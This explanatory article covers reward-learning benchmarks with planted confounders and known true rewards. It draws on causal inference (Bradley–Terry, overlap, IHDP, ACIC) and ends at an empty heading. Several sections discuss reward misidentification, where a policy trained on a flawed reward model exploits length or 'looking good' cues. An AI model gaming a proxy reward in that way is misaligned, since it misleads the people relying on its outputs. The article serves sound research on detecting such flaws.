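# Building reward-learning benchmarks with known confounders and ground truth

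## Reward models, confounding and why a known answer is needed

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers use one for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving helpful answers or having a robot arm feed a patient without spilling. They show people pairs of outputs and record which one each person picks. The reward model learns scores that fit these picks, and the developers use the scores to train another model, called the policy, or to select the best of several outputs.

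A reward model can fit preference data for a bad reason. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a model that has learned little more than to count words will fit the data well. This is hard to detect in ordinary preference data because nobody knows the rule that the preferences should follow. Some researchers therefore build datasets in which they choose the true reward themselves, hide it from the model, add a misleading correlation of known strength, and check what the reward model has learned. Much of the vocabulary comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions such as medicines and school programmes.

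### Scores from comparisons

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one output to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will pick A. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50, and if A's score is 3 higher, it is about 95.

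Fitting works in the opposite direction, inferring scores from picks. For each recorded comparison, the network computes two scores, and the formula converts them into a probability for the pick the person made. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which in the example is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to reward differences.

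The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the result. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this shift can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores on different prompts are therefore not on a common scale.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if people do not behave as Bradley and Terry assumed, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the preference probabilities in the data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. So the model is fitted to the frequencies in one dataset, whatever produced them. For outputs unlike any in the dataset, many different scoring rules fit equally well.

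### A pick as the outcome of a treatment

A patient's blood pressure might be 128 if she takes a pill and 136 if she doesn't. In causal inference, these two numbers are her potential outcomes, and the difference, −8, is the effect of the treatment on her. Another patient might have 140 with the pill and 138 without, an effect of +2. The average treatment effect over the two patients is −3. A conditional treatment effect is the average over only people with given characteristics, such as patients over sixty.

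Nobody can observe both numbers for one patient, because she either takes the pill or does not. The missing number has to come from other people, which works only if they are comparable. A randomised trial makes them comparable on average by using a coin flip to decide who gets the pill.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this scheme to preference data. The labeller takes the place of the patient, the treatment is the prompt together with the two responses, and the outcome is the labeller's choice. Each labeller has a potential choice for every prompt and pair of responses they could have seen, but the dataset records only the choice for the prompt and pair they saw. Under Bradley–Terry, the expected choice for a given prompt and pair is the sigmoid of the difference between two potential rewards. A reward model that scores a new answer is therefore making a causal prediction about what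 people would have chosen if they had seen that answer.

The translation is useful mainly because it leads people who work on reward models to ask how the treatment was assigned, which they seldom do. In a chat product, the user largely determines the treatment by typing the prompt, whereas a drug trial assigns it at random.

### Expertise and length

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use medical expertise to illustrate the problem. Doctors ask more questions about niche topics, and the answers to those questions are full of jargon. Doctors also like detailed technical answers more than other people do. Expertise is therefore a confounder, because it affects both the answers a person sees and how they judge them.

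An example with invented numbers shows the damage confounding can do. Suppose half the users are experts and half are lay users. Experts write 90% of the niche questions and 10% of the everyday ones, and every question comes with a technical answer and a plain one. The kind of question has no effect on which answer people want. For both kinds, 80% of experts and 30% of lay users pick the technical answer.

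| Kind of question | Written by experts | Experts who pick the technical answer | Lay users who pick the technical answer | Technical picks in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 90% | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Everyday | 10% | 80% | 30% | 35% |

A reward model given only the text will learn to score technical answers higher on niche questions and plain answers higher on everyday ones. If the questions had been assigned to users at random, users would have preferred the technical answer 55% of the time on both kinds. When a lay patient with a newly diagnosed rare disease then asks a niche question, they get a technical answer that 70% of lay users would have rejected.

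Length, by contrast, is a property of the answer and need not depend on the person who asked. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs, perhaps because one of the two models that wrote the answers is more capable and also writes longer answers. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls such a property a nuisance variable. It has no bearing on the true reward, but it may correlate with the features that do, through a shared cause or through the way someone collected the data. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) defines it by an intervention, in which changing the feature while holding fixed everything that matters leaves preferences unchanged.

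The literature often uses "confounder" for both statistical confounders and properties of the answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians type their own medical questions and choose between the answers of two language models. Its "Confounder analysis" adjusts the rankings for response length, headers, lists, bold text and citations, which are all properties of the answers. The statistical confounder here is the clinician's specialty and experience, which shapes the question and quite plausibly the choice, and adjusting for bold text does not control for it. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes removing length "as a confounding factor" when an AI judge compares models. Some models write longer answers and the judge favours longer answers, so length is what statisticians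 would call a mediator, a variable on the path from the model to the verdict.

This distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. To find out whether a reward model relies on length, an experimenter can pad an answer without improving it and see whether the score rises. Editing answers will not reveal the expertise problem, so the experimenter has to record who asked each question or assign the questions at random.

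Whether length is a nuisance also depends on what one wants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the right degree of conciseness differs between a summary and creative writing. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, requires only that length make no difference to the reward when the correctness of the answer is held fixed. A feature is a nuisance only relative to some true reward, which someone has to specify.

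Two more terms from causal inference, overlap and identifiability, apply to both examples. Overlap, also called positivity, means that every relevant combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. The expertise example needs some lay users who ask niche questions, and the length example needs some short good answers and some long bad ones. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. In the expertise example, the 80% and the 30% are identifiable if the dataset records who is an expert. Without that record they are not, because the same data could come from a world in which all users are alike, with 75% wanting technical answers to niche questions and 35% wanting them for everyday ones. More data of the same kind can fix thin overlap but not a failure of identifiability.

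### Why held-out data do not help

Developers normally check a reward model on held-out data, which are comparisons from the same source that weren't used in training. In the expertise example, the confounded model chooses the technical answer for niche questions, which agrees with 75% of the held-out picks, and the plain answer for everyday questions, which agrees with 65%. Its overall agreement is 70%. A model that had learned the coin-toss figure of 55% would always choose the technical answer and would agree with 55% of the picks. The confounded model therefore scores fifteen points higher, and it is the better model if the aim is to predict picks on that website as it stands.

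Suppose length is the confounder, and the longer answer is better in 90% of pairs. Labellers judge only quality but make mistakes, picking the better answer 80% of the time. A model that always chooses the longer answer then agrees with 74% of held-out picks, as does a model that ignores length and identifies the better answer in 90% of pairs. A developer cannot tell the two models apart from this score. On a shifted test, where the longer answer is better in only 10% of pairs, the length-based model drops to 26% and the other model stays at 74%.

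*Patterning in Practice* (2026), which proposes a way of removing biases from reward models, notes that surface cues "genuinely predict the chosen response" in the data. A model that uses them has made no statistical error, so a bigger sample need not correct it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues proved a version of this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simplified linear setting, weight on spurious features generally remains even with unlimited data. This weight can arise because chosen and rejected responses differ in those features on average, or because the features correlate with ones that matter. In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues conclude that collecting more comparisons from the same distribution does not remove the reliance on spurious features.

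A reward model's weight on length should fall to zero if picks follow a Bradley–Terry rule on quality alone, the model measures quality without error, and there is enough data with overlap. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so length still carries information about the quality they miss.

A shifted test built from real data by keeping only the pairs in which the shorter answer won can contain mostly wrong labels. In the length example, these pairs make up 26% of the data, and 18 of those 26 percentage points come from labellers who picked the worse answer by mistake, so about seven in ten of the test's labels would be wrong. Separating the mistakes from the real exceptions requires knowing which answer was better, which nobody knows for real data.

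These problems matter more when a policy is trained against the reward model, because training produces outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data and favours whichever score highest. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has low test error but, when optimised, produces a policy that does poorly on the true reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proved that scores on a fixed audit set cannot distinguish a bias that a developer has removed from one that has moved to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true reward on that set. The test therefore has to leave the original distribution, by shifting the correlation or by examining what a trained policy produces.

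Planting a confound meets both requirements, a known answer and a test that differs from the training data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses a simulated robot task in which the floor is blue in every preferred clip and grey in every rejected clip during training, and the colours swap at test time. A reward model that judges clips by floor colour will then favour the wrong ones.

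### What can serve as the known answer

Open-ended work has no neutral measure of quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of grading legal writing, points out that each method of assessment is itself a definition of quality and so cannot be used to judge between the others. The study therefore had a language model write at three intended levels of quality and treated the intended order as the truth. Most reward-learning benchmarks define "ground truth" in one of four other ways.

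The cleanest source of a known answer is a programmed reward. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm that Tien and colleagues use, the true reward depends on the distance between the tip of the arm and a target, with a penalty for large actions. The program labels pairs of simulated runs, and the learner sees only the labels. Afterwards, the same program can score anything the trained policy does, including behaviour nobody foresaw. The drawback is that neither the task nor the labellers are real.

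A benchmark can use real text and still have a known true reward if a rule computes that reward from annotated features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take answers already rated from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and define the true reward as a quarter of the first rating plus three quarters of the second. An answer rated 5 for truthfulness and 2 for following instructions scores 2.75, below an answer rated 2 and 4, which scores 3.5. Few people would endorse that ranking, but the true reward is known exactly, and the builder can choose pairs so that the two ratings correlate as strongly as desired. However, the rule can't score a policy's new answers until somebody rates them.

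Labels from a stronger model fill that gap, since the model can label any text at any time. The builder knows which labels the model gives but not why it gives them. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that verbosity and the order of the answers affect the judgments of language models used as graders. If the stronger model rates longer answers higher, length becomes part of the "true" reward, and a learner gets credit for counting words.

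An effect measured in a randomised trial is the only one of the four that comes from real people's choices, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses the gold standard. In the expertise example, a trial would recover the 55%. A trial that padded answers at random while keeping their content fixed would also show whether people prefer length for its own sake, but not whether a reward model should follow that preference. A trial gives an average for everyone or for a group, not the correct pick for a particular person and pair. That average also has sampling error. With 400 picks, an estimate of 55% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a method could arrive at 53% without being wrong.

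## When a reward model can learn the true reward despite a confounder

Few developers can randomly assign prompts and answers to people, so most reward models learn from non-randomised data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give five conditions under which an unlimited amount of such data would still reveal what people would choose. Moya and colleagues proved that preference training generally puts weight on nuisance features even with unlimited data. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the model, the labels and the sampling, all of which a benchmark builder can influence.

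### Conditions on the data

Let L(x; y, y′) be the choice a labeller would make if shown prompt x with answers y and y′, where 1 means y and 0 means y′. Consistency requires the recorded label to equal L for the prompt and pair the labeller saw. An interface that sometimes swapped the two answers before saving the click would violate it. The condition of no unobserved confounding requires labellers' potential choices to be independent of the prompt and pair they get. Overlap requires every prompt and pair to have some chance of appearing.

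Under these three conditions, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first proposition concludes that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the share of all labellers who would pick y if they saw this pair, and the right side is the share who did pick y among those who saw it. The two are equal because, without confounding, the labellers who saw the pair would choose as everyone else would. Overlap guarantees that some labellers saw the pair, and consistency means that their recorded labels are the choices they would make on seeing it.

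If choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model, inverting the sigmoid gives the difference in reward, r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share who pick y over y′. Only this difference is identifiable, because any term that depends only on the prompt x cancels.

Recovering a reward difference in this way assumes that everyone shares one reward function. In the expertise example, 55% of users would pick the technical answer under random assignment, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.20. But the difference is 1.39 for experts and −0.85 for lay users, so 0.20 is wrong for both groups. If the dataset records who is an expert, the same reasoning works within each group, provided that each group has some chance of being shown every kind of prompt and answer pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a case where this condition fails. Labellers who care about helpfulness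 write ordinary requests, and labellers who care about harmlessness write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. No amount of such data shows how the first group would judge answers to the second group's prompts.

Overlap at the level of whole texts is unattainable in practice, since a dataset holds a tiny fraction of the possible answers and often only one person judges each pair. Two other conditions replace it. Sufficiency of latent features means that some function maps each prompt and answer to a list of features, such as topic, correctness and tone, and that the reward depends on the text only through this list. Overlap among latent features means that every combination of those features, across the prompt and both answers, has some chance of appearing. Under these conditions, by the second proposition, the expected choice for a new pair equals the average recorded choice for pairs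 with the same features. A reward model can therefore score an answer whose wording is unlike anything in its training data, as long as the data covers the relevant combinations of features.

The proposition takes the list of features as given, but a neural network has to learn which features matter. If it misses one, it attributes part of that feature's influence to correlated features, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Including a nuisance feature by mistake does less harm in theory, because the recorded choices do not vary with it once everything that matters is held fixed. The network can learn this if the data overlap, but overlap then requires the data to cover more combinations of features.

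Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the five conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, for example, the data needs only enough variation to estimate each weight separately, not every combination of features.

Length does not in itself violate any of the conditions. If labellers ignore length and some good answers are short, the two propositions imply that unlimited data would show that length has no effect.

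### Mean differences and leakage

Moya and colleagues reach their less hopeful result by studying a score that is a weighted sum of core features, which determine the true reward, and nuisance features, which do not. Their analysis covers direct preference optimisation, and they show that a linear reward model is a special case. For each recorded comparison, they subtract the loser's features from the winner's. The average of these differences is μ, and Σ is the matrix of their average pairwise products. The Σ_cs part of this matrix contains the average products of core and nuisance differences.

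The mean difference μ affects training from the first step. When all weights are zero, the model predicts 50% for every pair, so each weight moves in proportion to its feature's entry in μ. If winners are longer than losers on average, length immediately gets a positive weight.

To find out whether that weight lasts, Moya and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line, 1/2 + t/4. The error is below 0.02 as long as the gap t between two scores stays within 1 in either direction. For a reward model with one core feature c and one nuisance feature s, training then settles at a nuisance weight of

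θ_s = 2(Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

The μ_s part comes from the mean difference. The Σ_cs part, which the paper calls leakage, arises because the nuisance feature correlates with the core one. By the theorem, if either μ_s or Σ_cs is non-zero, the nuisance weight is "generically" non-zero, meaning it is zero only if the two parts cancel exactly.

An example with invented numbers shows how they interact. Both features are scaled so that Σ_cc and Σ_ss are 1, Σ_cs is set to 0.5, and the mean core difference is set to 0.2.

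| Mean nuisance difference | Core weight | Nuisance weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

In the bottom row, winners and losers are equally long on average, but the model still learns to penalise length. Better answers tend to be longer in these data, so winners would also be somewhat longer if length had no effect on which answer won. Their equal average length means that, among equally good answers, the shorter one won more often. Balancing average length is therefore not enough to make length irrelevant. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to update a language model's factual knowledge, likewise notes that cancelling the mean difference in its own method does not remove the leakage.

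The nuisance weight is zero in the middle row because 0.1 is exactly the mean difference that the correlation with quality alone would produce (0.5 × 0.2).

### The case that the theorem sets aside

The labels determine μ, and a natural label rule produces this cancellation every time. Moya and colleagues treat the cancellation as a negligible exception because a random choice of μ and Σ would almost never produce it.

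Suppose choices follow a Bradley–Terry rule on the core feature alone, with true weight w. Let d_c and d_s be answer A's core and nuisance feature values minus answer B's. In the straight-line approximation, A wins with probability 1/2 + w·d_c/4. The winner-minus-loser difference in the nuisance feature is d_s when A wins and −d_s when B wins, so it averages w·d_c·d_s/2 for this pair. Averaging over all pairs gives μ_s = w·Σ_cs/2 and, likewise, μ_c = w·Σ_cc/2. Substituting these into the formula for θ_s makes the numerator zero.

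The conclusion holds without the approximation. The expected training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and the true weights, with zero on the nuisance, produce those probabilities. If the features vary enough to distinguish the weights, no other weights achieve as low a loss. For this combination of model, labels and sampling, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar are right that unlimited data is enough to learn the true reward.

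Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) therefore overstate the problem in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the theorem. They write that preference training makes AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value, even with unlimited data and no misspecified preferences, but correlation alone is not enough. However, a short training run can leave a reliance on nuisance features that a longer one would reduce. In the paper's simulation with Bradley–Terry labels based only on core features, the nuisance weight first overshot and then drifted down.

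### What makes the reliance permanent

A reward model can fail to learn the true reward because it cannot represent the rule that produced the labels. Flipping 10% of the labels at random can cause this, though many benchmark builders would think it harmless. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 point of quality in half the pairs and by 3 points in the other half, and labellers pick it 90% of the time in both cases. The nuisance feature sits on the better answer in 95% of pairs, but labellers ignore it, and every combination of quality gap and nuisance placement occurs. Minimising the exact loss over unlimited data still gives a weight of about 0.63 per point of quality and 0.91 on the nuisance.

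The model uses the nuisance because a score proportional to quality cannot predict a 90% preference for the better answer at both the 1-point and 3-point gaps. A weight of 2.20 on quality fits the 1-point gap but predicts 99.9% for the 3-point gap. The nuisance has the same size in every pair, so giving it weight brings the predictions closer to a constant 90%. The resulting model picks the worse answer whenever the gap is 1 point and the worse answer has the nuisance. That happens in 2.5% of training pairs, but in 47.5% of pairs in a shifted test where the worse answer has the nuisance 95% of the time.

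A more flexible network does not fully solve this problem. If people prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time each, Bradley–Terry scores imply that they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time, so no scores can reproduce a constant error rate over three levels of quality. Training instead fits the closest Bradley–Terry model, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar showed. Using a nuisance feature can bring that model closer to the actual preferences.

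Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's correlated-features experiment does not use Bradley–Terry labels either. Its labels contain no errors, apart from coin flips when two answers tie. Without errors, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and only weights that rank every pair correctly can bring it to zero. With unlimited data and enough training, the model would therefore learn the right order of answers but not the size of the reward differences, because a 100% preference rate implies an infinite difference.

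Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment also poses a different problem. Both of its correlated features, truthfulness and following instructions, count towards the true reward, so the model has to learn how much each one matters. It can learn this only from pairs where one answer is better on one feature and worse on the other. If the differences between the answers on the two features are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at a correlation of zero, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. They call the failure statistical because these pairs become scarce as the correlation rises but don't disappear unless it reaches 1. They trained on only one size of dataset at each correlation, so the claim that more data would fix the failure rests on the theory.

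Noisy measurement of quality is a second cause of permanent reliance on the nuisance. Suppose the model sees quality only through a core feature, which equals quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The nuisance equals quality plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimate of quality weights each reading by one over its noise variance, so the nuisance gets four times the weight of the core feature. More comparisons do not make either reading more accurate. Moya and colleagues offer a neural-network experiment with this structure as evidence that extra data do not help. Its noise scale is 1 on the core features and 0.15 on a shortcut feature. Sufficiency fails because the features the model sees do not fully determine the reward.

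Overlap can also fail. In a small example by Moya and colleagues, a core feature with a true weight of 0.1 and a nuisance feature appear together in every comparison where either differs. The data determine only the sum of the two weights. Gradient training that starts from zero moves both equally and would end at 0.05 each, regardless of the number of comparisons. A benchmark builder can accidentally cause the same failure by deleting records to create a confound.

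### Attaching the feature to quality or to the label

Builders who plant a nuisance feature also have to decide which answer gets it. If one answer in each pair is truly better, always by the same amount, and the builder flips 10% of the labels, the true rule, which always picks the better answer, agrees with 90% of the recorded labels. In 95% of pairs, the builder can attach the feature to either the truly better answer or the recorded winner.

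| Rule | Agreement if the feature follows quality | Agreement if the feature follows the label |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the truly better answer | 90% | 90% |
| Pick the answer with the feature | 86% | 95% |

The 86% is the sum of two cases. In 85.5% of pairs the feature is on the better answer and the label is correct, and in 0.5% the feature is on the worse answer and the label is wrong.

The most informative pairs are those where the worse answer has the feature. If the feature follows quality, these make up 5% of the data, and the labels still favour the better answer in 90% of them. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would have about 500 such pairs, with about 450 labelled in favour of the better answer. A model that can tell which answer is better therefore has evidence against the feature. The feature also doesn't help it predict the labels, since label errors are independent of where the feature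 is.

If the feature follows the label, quality and the feature point to different answers in 14% of pairs. The recorded winner is the answer with the feature in 9.5 of those 14 percentage points and the better answer in the other 4.5, so in these pairs the feature predicts the label better than quality does. The best predictor adds log-odds of 2.20 for quality and 2.94 for the feature. A correctly specified reward model will approach these weights as the data grow, because the placement of the feature gives evidence about which labels the builder flipped.

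This second design breaks the condition of no unobserved confounding. The builder edited the texts after seeing the labels, so the texts depend on the labellers' errors. The feature still meets Moya and colleagues' definition of a nuisance, since changing it would not change anyone's choice.

The data would look identical if labellers actually liked the feature, with log-odds of 2.94 in its favour. A commenter on Thornley and colleagues' post describes a realistic version of this, in which labellers pick whatever looks good at a low-effort glance and the AI puts nearly all its weight on looking good, "because that's the best possible predictor". No learning method can tell from the comparisons alone whether labellers were drawn to the feature or a builder added it afterwards. Ignoring the feature is right if a builder added it, but misrepresents the labellers' choices if they were drawn to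 it.

Suppose the builder runs a shifted test in which the recorded loser has the feature in 95% of pairs. The true rule still scores 90%, but the best predictor from training scores 5%, even though the training data supported it. If a method does well, its preference for quality must come from something other than the training data, such as a penalty on length or a restriction on which features the model may use. The test therefore measures whether the method's prior assumptions match the builder's intentions, and a method designed to ignore that kind of feature can pass without learning anything extra from the comparisons.

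Extra data can supply the missing information if someone knows what to collect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues add pairs in which a known edit changes the nuisance features of the winning answer and approximately preserves its core features. They label these pairs at random so that the model can learn which differences should not affect the reward.

If a builder removes the feature from both answers instead of reversing it, the best predictor can use only quality, and it scores 90%, the same as the true rule. A builder who ran only the reversed test would conclude that the model had failed to learn quality, when it had learned both quality and the feature.

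If the labels contain no errors, the recorded winner is always the better answer, so a feature that follows the label also follows quality. The two designs differ with real preference data, where the builder usually knows only which answer won, and any feature added on that basis follows the label. To make the feature follow quality, the builder has to define the true reward first, place the feature according to that reward, and draw the noisy labels last.

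## Simulated outcomes and simulated causal graphs

Causal-inference researchers usually build test data by fixing the true effects first and generating the noisy observations last. To test estimates of treatment effects, they mostly use semi-synthetic data, which combine real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes. To test methods that infer causal graphs, they often simulate all the data. In both fields, critics have found that incidental choices in the simulation can determine which method scores best.

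### The IHDP benchmark

The Infant Health and Development Program was a randomised trial of specialist home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill turned its data into the IHDP benchmark. The trial had no confounding because it was randomised, and like any real dataset it recorded only one potential outcome per child, so Hill had to add confounding and supply the missing outcomes.

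Hill created the confounding by removing the children of nonwhite mothers from the treated group but not the untreated group. This left 139 treated and 608 untreated children, 747 in total, with 25 recorded characteristics each. The two groups therefore differ systematically in characteristics associated with the mother's race. Some untreated children have no similar treated child, so overlap is incomplete for them. Hill mainly estimated the average effect on the treated children, which avoids this problem.

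She then discarded the real outcomes and simulated new ones. In the version that most machine-learning papers use, a child with characteristics x has these expected outcomes:

without visits: μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β)

with visits: μ₁(x) = xβ − ω

Here β is a list of 25 random weights. Each is 0 with probability 0.6, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with probability 0.1 each. A is a fixed offset, and ω is the value that makes the average effect on the treated children exactly 4. The recorded outcome is the expected outcome for the treatment the child actually had, plus noise. Drawing new weights gives a new dataset with the same children, and the standard collection contains 100 such datasets.

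Because of the exponential, how much the effect of the visits varies between children depends heavily on the weights drawn. If we ignore the offset and call the weighted sum xβ a child's score, then as the score goes from 0 to 1, the expected outcome without visits rises from 1 to 2.7 and the outcome with visits rises by 1, so the effect of the visits falls by 0.7. As the score goes from 3 to 4, the outcome without visits rises from 20.1 to 54.6 and the effect falls by 33.5. The visits therefore have similar effects on all the children in a draw with few non-zero weights, but very different effects in a draw with many large weights.

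Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, point out that Hill did not design these formulas to mimic any particular realistic response. She used them as one of several sets for comparing estimators. They became a standard test anyway, and *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) still describes IHDP as "widely adopted". Curth and van der Schaar call the formulas setup B, after Hill's paper, while *Reliable Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) uses specification "A" of a software package. Both follow the same 2017 paper by Shalit and colleagues, so the two labels probably refer to the same formulas.

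### The 77 settings of the 2016 competition

IHDP tests methods under only one set of formulas. For the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC), Dorie, Hill and colleagues organised a competition that used many sets, which they describe in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017). They built the data and other researchers submitted the methods, so no entrant could tailor the test to their own method.

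The organisers started from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, which followed pregnant women and their children between 1959 and 1974. They designed a hypothetical study of how birth weight affects a child's IQ and kept 4,802 records with 58 characteristics that a researcher might adjust for. Unlike Hill, they simulated the treatment as well as the outcome. They described the simulation as having six adjustable settings.

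| Dial | What it changes | Range over the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | Whether the formulas for treatment and outcome are linear or contain polynomials, steps and interactions (and, for outcomes, exponentials) | A linear fit explains 2% to 93% of the variance in outcomes |
| Share treated | Expected share of 35% or 65% | Mostly 20–38% or 41–67% |
| Overlap | Whether some untreated people have no treated counterpart | Every treated person keeps an untreated counterpart |
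| Alignment | How many terms the treatment and outcome formulas share | Correlation between treatment score and outcome from about 0 to 0.94 in size |
| Heterogeneity | How much the effect differs between people | Standard deviation of the effect from 0 to 2.06 |
| Effect size | No separate dial, since it follows from the others | Middle half of average effects from 0.57 to 0.79 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations of the outcome.

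To reduce overlap, the organisers chose people with extreme values on several characteristics and set their chance of treatment to zero. They put the same combinations of characteristics into the outcome formula, so that a method that extrapolates to these people will give wrong estimates.

Alignment controls how much confounding there is, because a characteristic can bias the estimate only if it enters both the treatment and outcome formulas. Its form in each formula matters too. Suppose the outcome depends on age and age squared. Adjusting for age is enough to remove the bias if treatment depends only on age, but the analyst has to adjust for both terms if treatment also depends on age squared.

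The simulation settings allow 216 combinations. The organisers dropped the trivial and redundant ones, kept 77, and generated 100 datasets for each, or 7,700 in all. Among the 30 submissions, those that modelled the outcome flexibly did best.

In *Comment*, a reply to the competition paper, the epidemiologist Hernán (2019) notes that none of the 77 settings contains hidden confounders, characteristics that would introduce bias if an analyst adjusted for them, or biased selection of people into the data. He concedes that the organisers had little choice. If low birth weight were only a sign of some harmful event in the womb, and the dataset did not record that event, every method would report an effect that does not exist. The competition therefore tested how well methods estimate an effect once someone has supplied the right characteristics, but could not test the subject knowledge needed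 to choose them. Similarly, a reward-learning benchmark that tells every learner which users are experts cannot show what happens when that information is missing.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) uses the datasets to compare an AI coding agent with human experts. It argues that the agent is less likely to have seen the solutions in training because the entrants' code never became public. But Dorie and colleagues put the code that generates the data on GitHub, and that code contains the true effects.

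### Why a small change reverses the ranking

Curth and van der Schaar wanted to know why TARNet beats causal forest on IHDP. TARNet is a neural network that estimates the effect indirectly, by estimating both potential outcomes and subtracting one from the other. Causal forest combines many decision trees to estimate the effect directly. Because the two differ in both model and strategy, Curth and van der Schaar added methods that differ in only one respect, such as a forest that estimates the two outcomes separately.

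The usual score on IHDP is PEHE (precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects), the root mean squared error of the predicted effects. Hill fixed the average effect at 4 but let individual effects vary freely, and their standard deviation ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across the 100 draws. Errors tend to grow with this spread, so a few draws dominate the average PEHE. Suppose method A has a PEHE of 0.3 in 95 draws and 20 in the other five, while method B has 0.6 and 10. B has the better average, 1.07 against 1.29, although its error is twice as large as A's in 95 of the 100 draws.

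The formulas also suit some methods better than others. The squared error of an indirect method is at most twice the sum of its squared errors on the two outcomes, so the outcome that is harder to learn largely determines its error. Some direct methods can do as well as if they had observed each person's effect, which is a great advantage when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. They don't have this advantage on IHDP, where the effect is a linear function minus an exponential and is about as hard to learn as the exponential. TARNet also benefits because both outcomes depend on the same score and its two outcome models share their internal features.

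Forests fit the exponential poorly because they predict by averaging over similar children, and most children similar to the highest scorers have lower scores and much lower outcomes. Curth and van der Schaar found that these few high-scoring children account for the major differences between forests and networks in draws with a large spread of effects. The forests did better than the networks when the spread was small.

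To test this explanation, they added μ₀(x) to the outcome with visits. This makes the effect linear (xβ − ω) and leaves the children, their treatments and their outcomes without visits unchanged. The change reversed "almost all conclusions on relative performance". Causal forest did best throughout, direct methods beat indirect ones, and networks no longer had a clear advantage, possibly because the forests' errors at the highest scores now affect both outcome estimates and cancel out.

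The ACIC data show a similar dependence. Curth and van der Schaar compared three settings that differ only in treatment effect heterogeneity. Direct methods did clearly better when the effect was the same for everyone, the methods performed similarly when heterogeneity was low, and indirect methods generally did better when it was high. Of the 77 ACIC settings, 2 have no heterogeneity, 32 have low heterogeneity and 43 have high, so an average over all 77 should favour indirect methods.

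Forests beat networks in these settings, even though the outcome formulas contain exponentials. The organisers had converted 27 count variables into binary ones before using them in the formulas, and a decision tree can represent such a variable with a single split. When Curth and van der Schaar gave the converted variables to both kinds of model, the networks improved substantially and the forests performed the same as before.

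Nobody knows the true formulas, so neither version of IHDP is the correct one. The additive version is arguably closer to medicine, where researchers often assume that many markers predict how a patient will fare with or without treatment and only a few predict the benefit. The finding that TARNet beats causal forest is a result about Hill's exponential formula. There is broader support for the finding that direct methods do better when the effect is simpler than the outcomes, since it has theory behind it and held on both benchmarks when the experimenters varied the relevant property. A reward-learning benchmark whose true reward is a weighted sum of ratings may likewise favour reward models that add up features.

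Curth and van der Schaar recommend varying such properties from the most to the least favourable for a proposed method. They also consider generators fitted to real data, such as RealCause, but expect these to favour methods that resemble the generator.

### Rankings on simulated and real data

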